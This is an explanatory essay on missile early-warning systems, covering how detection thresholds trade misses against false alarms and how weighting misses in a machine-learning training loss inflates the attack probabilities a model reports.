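# Why military warning AI trained to avoid missed attacks can overstate threats

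## How a warning system decides that an attack is under way

A missile early-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and people that watches for missile launches and tells a country's leaders whether an attack has begun. It can fail by not reporting a real attack, which is called a miss, or by reporting an attack when there is none, which is called a false alarm. Militaries usually treat a miss as far worse, because a nuclear strike that arrives without warning could destroy the forces and leaders meant to answer it. Armed forces are now looking to use machine learning to help with warning. If developers train the software above all to avoid misses, it may learn to overstate threats.

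The American system is the best documented. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, equipment and procedures that let the president learn of an attack and order a response.

### From a hot spot to an assessment

The first evidence of a launch is usually heat. Infrared satellites detect the plume of a burning rocket motor during the boost phase, the first minutes of flight. The main American constellation, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), has two sensors on each of its geosynchronous satellites. One scans the Earth continuously, and the other watches chosen areas with greater sensitivity. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System* fact sheet, the sensors process some data in orbit and transmit the events they detect, but they also send down the raw data so that computers on the ground can analyze the same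 scene. Public accounts differ on how soon a launch is detected. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) puts the first detection within seconds of launch, while *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) puts it within minutes.

A hot spot can come from a missile, but also from sunlight on cloud or a jet's afterburner. Software therefore compares successive observations and joins those that seem to come from one moving object into a track, an estimate of the object's position, speed and direction. If the software links unrelated readings, it creates a track for a missile that does not exist.

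The next step is to classify the object, which means deciding what it is and whether it threatens anyone the system protects. U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, set out the procedure in a 2011 instruction that it may since have replaced. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) goes through the released text. The instruction separates detection (picking out an event from a background of aurora, solar glare and interference) from discrimination (sorting the events that threaten American interests from those that do not). The command centres are then notified. A launch counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, interests and allies elsewhere. Pre-planned American and Canadian launches have their own category.

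Once the missile rises above the horizon, ground-based radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain begin to track it independently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes this principle, "dual phenomenology", as using two independent sources that rely on different physics. For example, a patch of glare that triggers a false detection in an infrared sensor returns no radar echo.

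Staff at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, then weigh both streams against current intelligence and pass an assessment up the chain of command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how this worked in the Cold War. The command director contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a "missile display conference", and then told the participants whether the launch threatened North America. Nearly all such calls ended without escalation. Hayes cites figures from a 1985 thesis in which only six events led to the more serious "threat assessment conference".

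Automation runs all through this chain already, but mostly of an older kind. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe early warning as relying on rule-based AI, whose output human operators validate. Engineers write the if-then rules by hand. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that such rules work well in predictable settings and often badly in new ones. A machine-learning model instead extracts its own rules from examples, and it could take over work at almost any step:

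- At the sensor, it could flag readings that suggest a fault in the equipment rather than an event in the world.
- In tracking and classification, it could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, or compare its infrared signature with those of earlier launches.
- In assessment, it could fuse many data streams into one picture. NORAD's Pathfinder software already combines more than 300 sensors.

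The first two come from Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), and most of the uses it describes are meant to reduce false alarms. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, likewise expect AI-driven fusion to cut false positives while speeding up confirmation. The worry is therefore that these systems could overstate threats as a side effect, contrary to their developers' stated aims.

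### The minutes that launch under attack leaves

A warning system has little time to decide whether an attack is under way. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, describes launch under attack as the option to fire American land-based missiles after Russian missiles have taken off but before they reach their targets about thirty minutes later. The American missiles sit in fixed silos that an attacker can target, so a president may lose them by waiting but cannot recall them after launch.

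An attack could leave less than thirty minutes to respond. In a brief on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service notes that missiles from submarines close to the coast might arrive in half that time, and Sankaran gives a range of eight to 35 minutes. Detection, radar confirmation, assessment, the conference call, transmission of the order and the launch itself must all fit within that time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best. Either estimate leaves little time to recheck doubtful data.

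According to a 2019 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a president under this time pressure might fail to answer a real attack or might answer a false one. The analysis proposes a delayed response, "decide under attack". An earlier critique from the Carter era, declassified and published by the National Security Archive, granted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

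A president has the option to launch under attack but is not obliged to. Submarines at sea might well survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early, so a president can choose to wait. Defenders of the option add that no president is likely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That seems right in peacetime, but it is less reassuring in the middle of a war, when people already half expect an attack.

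### Two errors and one threshold

A warning system has to turn uncertain evidence into a yes-or-no decision about whether an attack is under way. Suppose the software scores each window of time, with higher scores for stronger evidence of an attack, and raises an alarm when a score is above a set threshold. An attack that scores above the threshold is a hit, and one that does not is a miss. A window with no attack that scores above the threshold is a false alarm.

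In an invented example, attacks occur in 1 of every 10,000 windows. This frequency of real attacks among all the cases the system judges is called the base rate. The detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet windows. Over a million windows, it will report 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms in the 999,900 quiet windows, so only 99 of its roughly 1,100 alarms will be real.

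The share of alarms that turn out to be real is the predictive value. To get it, divide the probability of a correct alarm by the probability of any alarm:

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.0009999) ≈ 9%

A detector that is working properly can still produce more false alarms than real ones, because quiet windows outnumber attacks so heavily that even a tiny error rate adds up. The base rate of one in 10,000 is probably too high. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the U.S. Air Force detected and tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014, and none was a nuclear attack on the United States. Hayes writes that staff at the Colorado base that runs the satellites typically count six to 20 missile launches in an uneventful shift, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. If the base rate were one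 in a million, only about one in a thousand of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more attacks. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at each possible threshold. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal line, while a good detector's curve bows towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low. The table gives four points on one such curve, assuming that scores in quiet windows and attack windows follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the second row matches the example.

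| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | 1% |
| As in the example | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| High | 95.5% | 0.01% | 49% |
| Very high | 87.5% | 0.001% | 90% |

In the bottom row of the table, nearly every alarm is real, but the system misses one attack in eight. In the top row, it misses one in a thousand, but 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The sensors and software are the same in every row. STRATCOM also acknowledges that the relationship between doing the job and the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The evidence cannot determine which row to choose, because the choice depends on how harmful missed attacks and false alarms would be.

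Only better evidence reduces both errors, by moving the whole curve towards the corner. Dual phenomenology is meant to provide that evidence. If a second detector is as good as the first, with fully independent errors, and the alarm sounds only when both agree, false alarms fall to one quiet window in a million and the predictive value rises to 99%, although the hit rate falls to 98%. Adding the two scores before applying a threshold works better still. On the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that allows a tenth of the original false alarms would miss about 0.004% of attacks, compared with 1% for the single detector.

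The protection from using two kinds of sensor depends on the sensors being independent. A satellite and a radar rarely fail for the same physical reason, but if a program combines their data, an error in that program can undo the protection.

### What training adds

A machine-learning model is a large formula with adjustable numbers. In training, developers give it examples with known answers, such as a recording of a launch or one of sunlight. A second formula, called the loss function, scores the model's errors, and a computer adjusts the model's numbers to make the total score smaller. Training uses no other measure of success, so changing the loss function changes what the model learns.

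One common loss function is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model put the chance of attack at 10%, its loss is about 0.1 if the window was quiet and 2.3 if an attack came. Over many examples, a model minimizes its average loss by stating probabilities that match the real frequencies. Such a model is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the windows to which it gives a 5% chance of attack contain one.

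A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. If it answered "1 in 10,000" for every window in the example, it would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish windows with an attack from those without one. Calibration is also hard to verify where it matters most, in nuclear crises, because checking it takes many cases with known outcomes. Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that little data from such crises exists. Developers would have to rely on tests, simulations and other kinds of conflict, so they would choose the share of attacks in the training examples.

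Calibration makes it possible to distinguish an alarm preference from a threat bias, though both can look like jumpiness. Given the example's alarm and no other evidence, the correct probability of attack is 9%. A commander may reasonably raise the alert level at 9% because a missed attack would be so damaging. This is an alarm preference, a choice about when to act. If the system's screen shows 90% on the same evidence, the system has a threat bias, and anyone who believes the screen will think an attack is far more likely than it is.

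### The claim as a chain

The claim that AI trained to avoid missed attacks will overstate threats, and so make war more likely, has five premises:

1. Militaries hold a miss to be worse than a false alarm.
2. This preference enters the training of the warning system, for instance through a loss function that punishes misses more heavily.
3. Such training distorts the threat that the system reports, making attack look more probable than the evidence warrants.
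4. The people who receive the reports do not correct the distortion.
5. Rivals react to the resulting alarms, or to the military moves that follow them, in ways that deepen the crisis.

The second premise does not follow from the first, because a military that cares enormously about misses can adjust only the threshold and leave the model's training unchanged. The third premise is technical and can be addressed with mathematics and experiments, while the fourth concerns people. American policy keeps a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decision, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a satellite warning of five incoming missiles. Officers might not treat a learned system's output with the same suspicion.

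The fifth premise can be true even when the third is false. A system with perfectly calibrated probabilities and a low alert threshold still produces many false alarms, and a rival that sees bombers disperse cannot know that the order followed an estimated 9% chance of attack.

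## When it is rational to prefer false alarms

A military can reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one missed attack. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives the probability of attack at which an alarm becomes worthwhile, which can be far below 50%. The military must still choose this threshold even with better software. Scurich (2022), writing about algorithms that help decide whom to put on a no-fly list, notes that the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

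### The threshold that follows from the costs

Let p be the probability of an attack, given all the evidence at hand. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm, each measured against what the right decision would have brought. Silence does harm only if an attack is under way, so its expected cost is p × C_M. An alarm does harm only if there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

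p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

Adding p × C_F to both sides and dividing by C_F + C_M gives the threshold:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for warning is a 50% probability of attack. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) states the same rule for any yes-or-no decision. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to value a missed attack in lives or dollars.

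A commander with a cost ratio of 99 should therefore act on an alarm in the running example, where the chance of a real attack is 9%. Over a million windows, acting on every alarm wastes about 1,000 responses. Ignoring every alarm means failing to respond to 99 attacks that the system detected, which does as much harm as 9,801 false alarms.

McKay and Efferson (2010) use a similar model in *The Subtleties of Error Management* to show that the threshold drops fastest while a miss is only modestly worse than a false alarm. The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 10% when a miss is nine times as bad, 1% at 99 times, and 0.1% at 999 times. A military can therefore act on a weak belief that an attack has begun without holding an extreme view of how bad a miss would be.

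### How strong the evidence must be

A 1% threshold sounds as if any flicker on a sensor would cross it. It does not, because attacks are so rare that the probability starts far below 1%. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for electronic signals, makes this visible by restating the rule in terms of the evidence alone. The likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of seeing this evidence during an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a quiet window. Multiplying the odds of attack before the evidence by L gives the odds after it. The alarm is worthwhile when those final odds exceed C_F / C_M, which means

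L > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

With the shared numbers, the right-hand side is (1/99) × 9,999 = 101. To justify an alarm, the evidence must be 101 times as likely in an attack as in a quiet window, even though a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

In *The Paranoid Optimist*, the psychologists Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply this rule to an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass, where there are nine sticks for every snake. If overlooking a snake is 50 times as harmful as retreating needlessly, the animal should retreat even when the evidence favours a stick by five to one. If snakes are rare and not very dangerous, it should retreat only when the evidence favours a snake. Nuclear attack is extremely dangerous, but at one window in 10,000 it is also rare enough that an alarm should require evidence favouring an attack.

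The rule can also identify the best of the four threshold settings on the example's ROC curve. The table counts errors over a million windows and weights each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 99. The last column gives the ratio of these weights at which each setting would be the best on the curve.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Best if a miss is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
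| Low | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 79,000 |
| As in the example | 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| High | 4.5 | 100 | 540 | 42 |
| Very high | 12.5 | 10 | 1,200 | 2 |

The high threshold has the lowest expected loss of the four, although it misses more than four times as many attacks as the example's setting. The best threshold lies between those two, where L is 101 and the system catches about 97% of attacks with 185 false alarms. The example's threshold is too low even though its alarms are worth heeding, because the 9% probability of attack after an alarm is an average over strong and marginal scores. A score that only just crosses that threshold is about eight times as likely in an attack as in a quiet window, which leaves the probability of attack at 0.08%.

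The required evidence also depends on the base rate. Suppose a crisis raises the base rate to one window in 100. The probability threshold stays at 1%, but the required likelihood ratio falls from 101 to 1, so any evidence that favours attack is enough. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, find a similar swing in HIV screening. With costs held constant, differences in infection rates between the tested populations would move the best threshold from a likelihood ratio of 3,000 to one near 1. A commander who overestimates the chance of war by a factor of ten lowers the required likelihood ratio about as much as one who overstates the cost of a miss by the same factor.

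### A rule that needs no costs

Nobody has a reliable base rate for nuclear attack, and people disagree about how much harm a missed attack or a false alarm would do. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson (1933) developed an approach that needs neither a base rate nor an estimate of harm in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, rather than trying to judge whether each hypothesis is true.

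A warning system tests the hypothesis that a window is quiet and raises the alarm when it rejects that hypothesis. The designer first fixes a tolerable false-alarm rate, then looks for the test that catches the most attacks at that rate. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma* shows that, for two fully specified hypotheses, no test with the same false-alarm rate catches more attacks than one that puts a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. Both approaches therefore rank the evidence the same way and differ only in how they set the cut-off. A designer who allows false alarms in 0.1% of quiet windows gets the example's detector, with its 99% hit rate.

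Setting a limit on the false-alarm rate is practical because a commander may know how many false alarms a crew can handle in a shift but not how bad a missed attack would be. The limit still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is the best choice only if a miss is about 1,300 times as bad. If the base rate of attacks is really one in a million, the same false-alarm rate implies that a miss is about 130,000 times as bad. Neyman and Pearson acknowledged this judgement, comparing it to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner and writing that the balance between the errors "must be left to the investigator".

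Buyers can also set requirements for the wrong error rate. Swets and colleagues report that purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly required a high hit rate without specifying a false-alarm rate. In another of their cases, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration considered a luggage scanner that would catch 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags, with an estimated five million false alarms for each explosive found.

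### Smoke detectors and evolution

Animals face the same trade-off, and biologists have used it to explain why bodies and minds so often react to dangers that are not there. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, while staying put when there is a lion means a loss of 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100 / 10,000, or 1%. The two errors are in the same ratio as in the warning example, because a miss loses 9,900 calories more than a timely escape and a false alarm wastes 100. Nesse concludes that 99% of escapes will be false alarms, and that this is normal. That figure applies only to noises at the threshold, since louder or closer ones will more often come from a lion.

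Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extend the idea to human judgement. They argue that if one kind of error repeatedly did more harm over evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured minds biased towards the less harmful error, even if that meant more errors overall. They compare this bias to that of fire alarms. The bias can also be towards underestimating. On their account, men overestimate women's sexual interest, but women underestimate men's willingness to commit, because misplaced trust was the more harmful mistake for women.

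The argument holds for lions and smoke, but it depends on conditions that a warning system may not meet. The response must do little harm, and it must work. The asymmetry must also recur, because natural selection sets the threshold over a very long series of encounters, some of them fatal. No missile-warning system has faced a real nuclear attack, so people set its threshold by judgement rather than experience. The level of danger must also stay roughly the same. *Evolutionary psychiatry*, a paper on evolutionary approaches to mental disorder, describes how defences suited to a more dangerous past cause needless suffering in a safer present. A warning system set for a crisis would overreact in peacetime for the same reason. Finally, running from a noise does not make a lion more likely to attack, but a rival state may respond to an alarm with preparations of its own.

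### Telling a preference from a bias

A warning system might sound the alarm whenever it puts the probability of attack at 1% or higher, and display that probability with the alarm. If attacks follow 1% of the alarms that display "1%", then 99 of every 100 such alarms are false. The system is still not overstating the threat, though it may seem too quick to see one, because the probability it displays is accurate. It sounds so many false alarms because its threshold is set low to avoid missing attacks.

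Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, illustrate the point with a bet that offers a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Taking the bet is sensible even though the person will nearly always lose, and it doesn't require a mistaken belief about the odds.

Error management theory has tended to blur this distinction. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", which makes a cautious act count as a belief in danger. One of their main examples is looming sound. In experiments by the psychologist John Neuhoff, listeners judged sounds that were growing louder to be closer, and approaching faster, than matched sounds that were fading. Haselton and Nettle explain that it is better to be ready too early than too late.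 McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and start moving early. On their view, a distorted estimate helps only if something prevents an accurate one, such as exact inference needing too much brain tissue.

Efferson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which unequal stakes changed people's choices, as rational choice theory predicts, but a cue meant to trigger an evolved bias towards detecting other agents had no detectable effect. This is only weak evidence that such biases are absent, because the cue may have failed to trigger one, and their model suggests that the effects of biased beliefs can be hard to detect in behaviour.

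Computers have less need than brains to distort their estimates, since a program can store the probability of an attack separately from how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. But the people reading the screen might create a reason to distort them. If officers ignored everything below 50%, an engineer could get the right reaction to a 1% danger by displaying 60%. This can be harmless for a single decision. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that a distorted score can lead to the same choices as a calibrated one if the threshold moves to match, provided that higher scores still mean higher true probabilities. But the same warning informs many decisions. A 1% chance of attack may justify waking a general but not launching missiles, and a reader who sees 60% cannot tell that the number was meant only for the first decision.

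Many alarms don't report a probability. An officer who knows that a red light comes on at a 1% chance of attack won't be misled, but one who takes it to mean "attack" will badly overestimate the danger. An observer also can't tell whether a system overstates threats by counting its alarms. McKay and Efferson show that the same cautious behaviour can come from a stronger belief in the danger, a higher estimate of how bad a miss would be, or many combinations of the two. One way to tell is to change how heavily misses are weighted against false alarms and check whether the reported probabilities change. An alarm preference affects how often the system sounds the alarm but not the probabilities it reports. If the system reports a higher probability of attack merely because misses are weighted more heavily, as can happen when the weights are used in training, it has a threat bias.

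### How much worse a miss really is

The ratio of 99 is an assumption, and no single ratio can be right for every use of a warning, because the harm a false alarm does depends on what it sets off. Swets and colleagues suggest several thresholds for a series of graded actions. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, illustrates this with a hypothetical cargo scanner that catches 90% of threats but whose alarms are real only 15% of the time. If its alarms send the item to a better scanner, the two together catch 88% of threats, and 78% of their final alarms are real. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to another scan, so a low threshold there makes sense. The conference calls in the American warning system have a similar role to the second scanner.

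Even false alarms that do little harm individually wear away trust as they accumulate. Cazares warns that operators of military threat detectors may come to ignore a system that alarms too often, or turn it off. A threshold set low to avoid missed attacks can therefore lead operators to miss them. Swets and colleagues recount that the Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners shut down because they were distracting pilots and air traffic controllers.

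A low threshold is hardest to justify when the response is to launch. A launch on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If that is as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, the threshold is 50%, and if it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%.

The harm from a miss includes only what a timely alarm could have prevented. Launching missiles from their silos preserves the ability to retaliate but does not stop the warheads already on their way. A state whose submarines survive keeps much of that ability anyway, so it can wait for conclusive evidence. If survivable forces reduce the harm from a miss to a tenth, the ratio falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises to 9.2%. The example's alarm, at 9.0%, then no longer justifies the response.

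The strength of this argument depends on the state and the action. A country with a few missiles at known sites could lose its whole deterrent, and so could one whose rival learns to find its submarines. Even a state with secure submarines may lose its leaders or the communication links that carry their orders. It therefore has reason to move leaders to safety on weak evidence, since doing so causes little disruption and can be reversed, while holding back its missiles.

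When both errors are terrible, changing the threshold mostly makes one disaster less likely and the other more likely. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024) models mathematically how organisms should handle such trade-offs. In the model, the best degree of bias depends on the difference between the harms of the two errors, while the best amount of effort to put into telling the two situations apart depends on their sum. For decisions about launching nuclear weapons, the sum is enormous and the difference is disputed, which favours spending on better sensors and allowing more time over making the alarm more sensitive.

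If a missed nuclear attack is infinitely bad, as people sometimes say, then C_M is infinite and the formula gives a threshold of zero. Because the probability of attack is never exactly zero, the alarm would sound in every window and carry no information. A large enough finite C_M would have the same effect. When the example's detector stays silent, the chance that it has missed an attack is about one in a million, so if a miss were more than about a million times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm would have to sound even then. Any military that sometimes turns its alarm off is therefore treating a miss as finitely bad, whether or not it has ever worked out how bad.

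## How a weighted training loss inflates the reported threat

A developer who judges a miss to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm can train the model in the ordinary way and set the alarm to sound at a 1% probability of attack. Many developers instead put this ratio into the loss function, so that a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm during training. If the model learns equally well either way, the alarm will sound in the same cases, but the weighted model will report a much higher probability of attack.

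### The inflation formula

Suppose the evidence in a window makes the true probability of attack q, and the model reports a score s. Under cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss function described earlier, the loss is −log s if there is an attack and −log(1 − s) if there is not. Weighted training multiplies the loss for attacks by w. Over many windows with the same evidence, the average loss is

−wq log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

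A higher score reduces the loss from attacks and increases the loss from quiet windows. The total is smallest where these two effects balance, at wq / s = (1 − q) / (1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If w is 1, the best score is q, which is why ordinary training tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If w is larger, the best score is higher than q. Weighted training multiplies the odds of an attack (the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack) by w.

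| True probability of attack | Score after training with w = 99 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 9% | 91% |
| 50% | 99% |

In the running example, an alarm means a 9% chance of attack, but a model trained with missed attacks weighted 99 times as heavily as false alarms would report 91%, which is a threat bias.

The inflated score still leads to the right decision if the alarm sounds at 50%. A score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 1%, which is the correct threshold when a missed attack is treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who checks only whether the alarm sounds in the right windows will therefore not notice that the scores are inflated.

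The scores of real neural networks can closely match the formula. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in a set of 112,120 chest X-rays, using weights of 1 to 1, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. For each image they averaged the scores of 80 networks to reduce the effect of random variation between training runs. With equal weights, the scores matched the actual frequency of pneumonia. With heavier weights, the scores exceeded it by about as much as the formula predicts.

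### Balanced training data

Developers also adjust training because the events they want to detect are rare. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary models typically caught none of the patients with a condition at a risk threshold of 50%, in simulated data where 1% of patients had it. That threshold is far too high for such a rare condition, and lowering it solves the problem. But developers often change the mix of training examples instead. They may copy the rare cases (oversampling), discard many of the common ones (undersampling), or use a method such as SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by blending the features of real ones.

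Copying rare examples has the same effect on the loss as weighting them. If each recorded attack appears 99 times in the training data, its loss is counted 99 times, just as it would be with w = 99. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a hospital alert system, rules out oversampling because it would distort the base rate. Yet the system's training weights rare events about 22 to 1, which distorts the base rate in the same way unless a later step corrects it.

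A common choice is to train on half attacks and half quiet windows. If real attacks occur in one window in 10,000, this multiplies the model's reported odds of attack by 9,999. The model gives a window 50% when the evidence points neither way, because attacks were as common as quiet windows in training. It gives the running example's alarm 99.9%, or odds of 990 to 1. Those odds correctly measure how strongly the evidence favours an attack, but they leave out how rare attacks are. Dividing them by 9,999 gives odds of about 1 to 10, which is the correct probability of 9%.

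*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, by Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, proposes a correction of this kind. In their simulations and in data from a stroke trial, the corrected predictions were generally much better calibrated than uncorrected predictions from models trained on balanced data, and they separated patients just as well.

The developer of a nuclear warning system must choose what share of the training examples are attacks, and half is a convenient choice. If the developer also weights misses 99 times as heavily as false alarms, the effects of the two choices multiply. The system then overstates the odds of attack by a factor of almost a million, and it gives a score of 99% to a window whose evidence points neither way.

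### Counting the cost twice

An inflated score is especially harmful if someone weights misses more heavily a second time when deciding whether to act. Suppose a commander believes a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm but does not know that the training loss already included that weight. The commander reads the score as a probability and acts whenever it exceeds 1%. A score of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The true odds are 99 times lower, or 1 to 9,801, which is a probability of about 0.01%. The commander is therefore acting as if a miss were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm, although neither the commander nor the developer believes that.

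In the running example, 0.01% is also the base rate, so almost any hint of an attack now triggers an alarm. The evidence has to be only 1.02 times as likely in an attack as in a quiet window, compared with 101 times under the correct rule. If scores are bell-shaped, as assumed earlier, false alarms over a million windows rise from 185 to about 3,300, while the system catches three more of the 100 attacks. If each miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the total harm is nearly seven times the harm under the correct threshold.

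The double counting matters more in a crisis. If the base rate rises to one window in 100, the commander will act unless the evidence favours a quiet window by more than 99 to 1.

The developer and the commander can inflate the threat while both acting reasonably, because each allows for the harm of a missed attack without knowing that the other has done so too.

### Choosing and learning

In the discussion so far, the weighted model has learned as much from the evidence as the ordinary one and differed only in what it reports. But weighted training may also make a model learn less. Caplin, Martin, Marx and the economist David Autor studied this possibility in a later paper, *Misaligned by Design* (2025), where they tested the common assumption that a model will serve people's aims best if its training uses a loss function that reflects those aims.

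They separate two tasks that training performs at once: learning which patterns distinguish one class of image from another, and choosing an output based on what the model has learned and how bad each error would be. Loss weights guide the choice correctly by making the model favour the class that would be worse to miss. But the same loss function also determines which patterns training strengthens.

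Weighting attacks more heavily can weaken learning. Suppose a model gives a group of windows a 50% chance of attack, then finds a pattern that divides the group into equal halves with true probabilities of 20% and 80%. Under the ordinary loss function, finding the pattern reduces the average loss by 0.19. If attacks are instead weighted 99 to 1, scaled so that the average weight stays at one (1.98 for attacks and 0.02 for quiet windows), the model scores the whole group at 99% before it finds the pattern. Afterwards it scores the 20% half at 96% and the 80% half at 99.7%. The average loss falls by only 0.008 because the scores are close to 100% with or without the pattern.

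Increasing both weights together would not help much. Autor and colleagues point out that developers would have to offset the larger loss with smaller adjustments at each step to keep training numerically stable.

To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers compared two procedures. In weighted training, they included the weights in the loss function. In ex post weighting, they trained the model without weights and then applied the inflation formula to its output. Both procedures produced scores that accounted for the cost ratio, so any difference between the scores had to come from what the model had learned.

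One set of experiments used 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label, and a 121-layer neural network. The researchers emphasized one of four findings at a time, weighting it 99 to 1 against every other class, and also tried weighting every class by its rarity. The other set used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, with a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network. Here they emphasized the category the model found hardest, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They ran each procedure five times for each choice of weights.

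The table shows the average improvement from ex post weighting over weighted training. Weighted loss is the quantity that weighted training is designed to minimize. Classification utility scores the final decisions, counting a correct identification of the emphasized class 99 times as much as any other correct identification.

| Emphasized class | Reduction in weighted loss | Gain in classification utility |
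|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Infiltration (a shadow in the lung) | 1.40% | 0.00% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| All X-ray classes, weighted by rarity | 3.73% | 4.00% |
| Cat | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple tree | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Weighted training did worse even on the weighted loss it was designed to minimize. For pneumonia, its average loss was 0.805, compared with 0.749 for ex post weighting. In every experiment except the one on infiltration, all five runs with ex post weighting had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training.

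The gains in decisions were much smaller, and for two of the lung and heart findings there were none. This is partly because a better probability changes a decision only if it moves across the decision threshold. The 27% reduction in loss for cats is also small in absolute terms, from 0.033 to 0.024.

Removing the weights helps only if someone applies the cost ratio later. Autor and colleagues also tested the unweighted model's output without adjustment, and it did significantly worse than weighted training on the weighted measures. A military that removed the weights but kept the alarm threshold at 50% would miss many attacks.

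It is uncertain how much of the learning effect would carry over to a warning system. Autor and colleagues report that earlier work on a simpler task, classifying cases as pneumonia or no pneumonia, found effects in the same direction but too small to matter much in practice. Separating attacks from quiet windows is similar to that simpler task, while also having to identify the type of missile is closer to the experiments in the table.

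They also note that weighting can strengthen the reward for learning when probabilities are extreme. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, small improvements reduce the loss more than in ordinary training when the true probability is below 1%, as it is in nearly all quiet windows. But rarity alone does not remove the problem, since weighted training still did worse when only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia.

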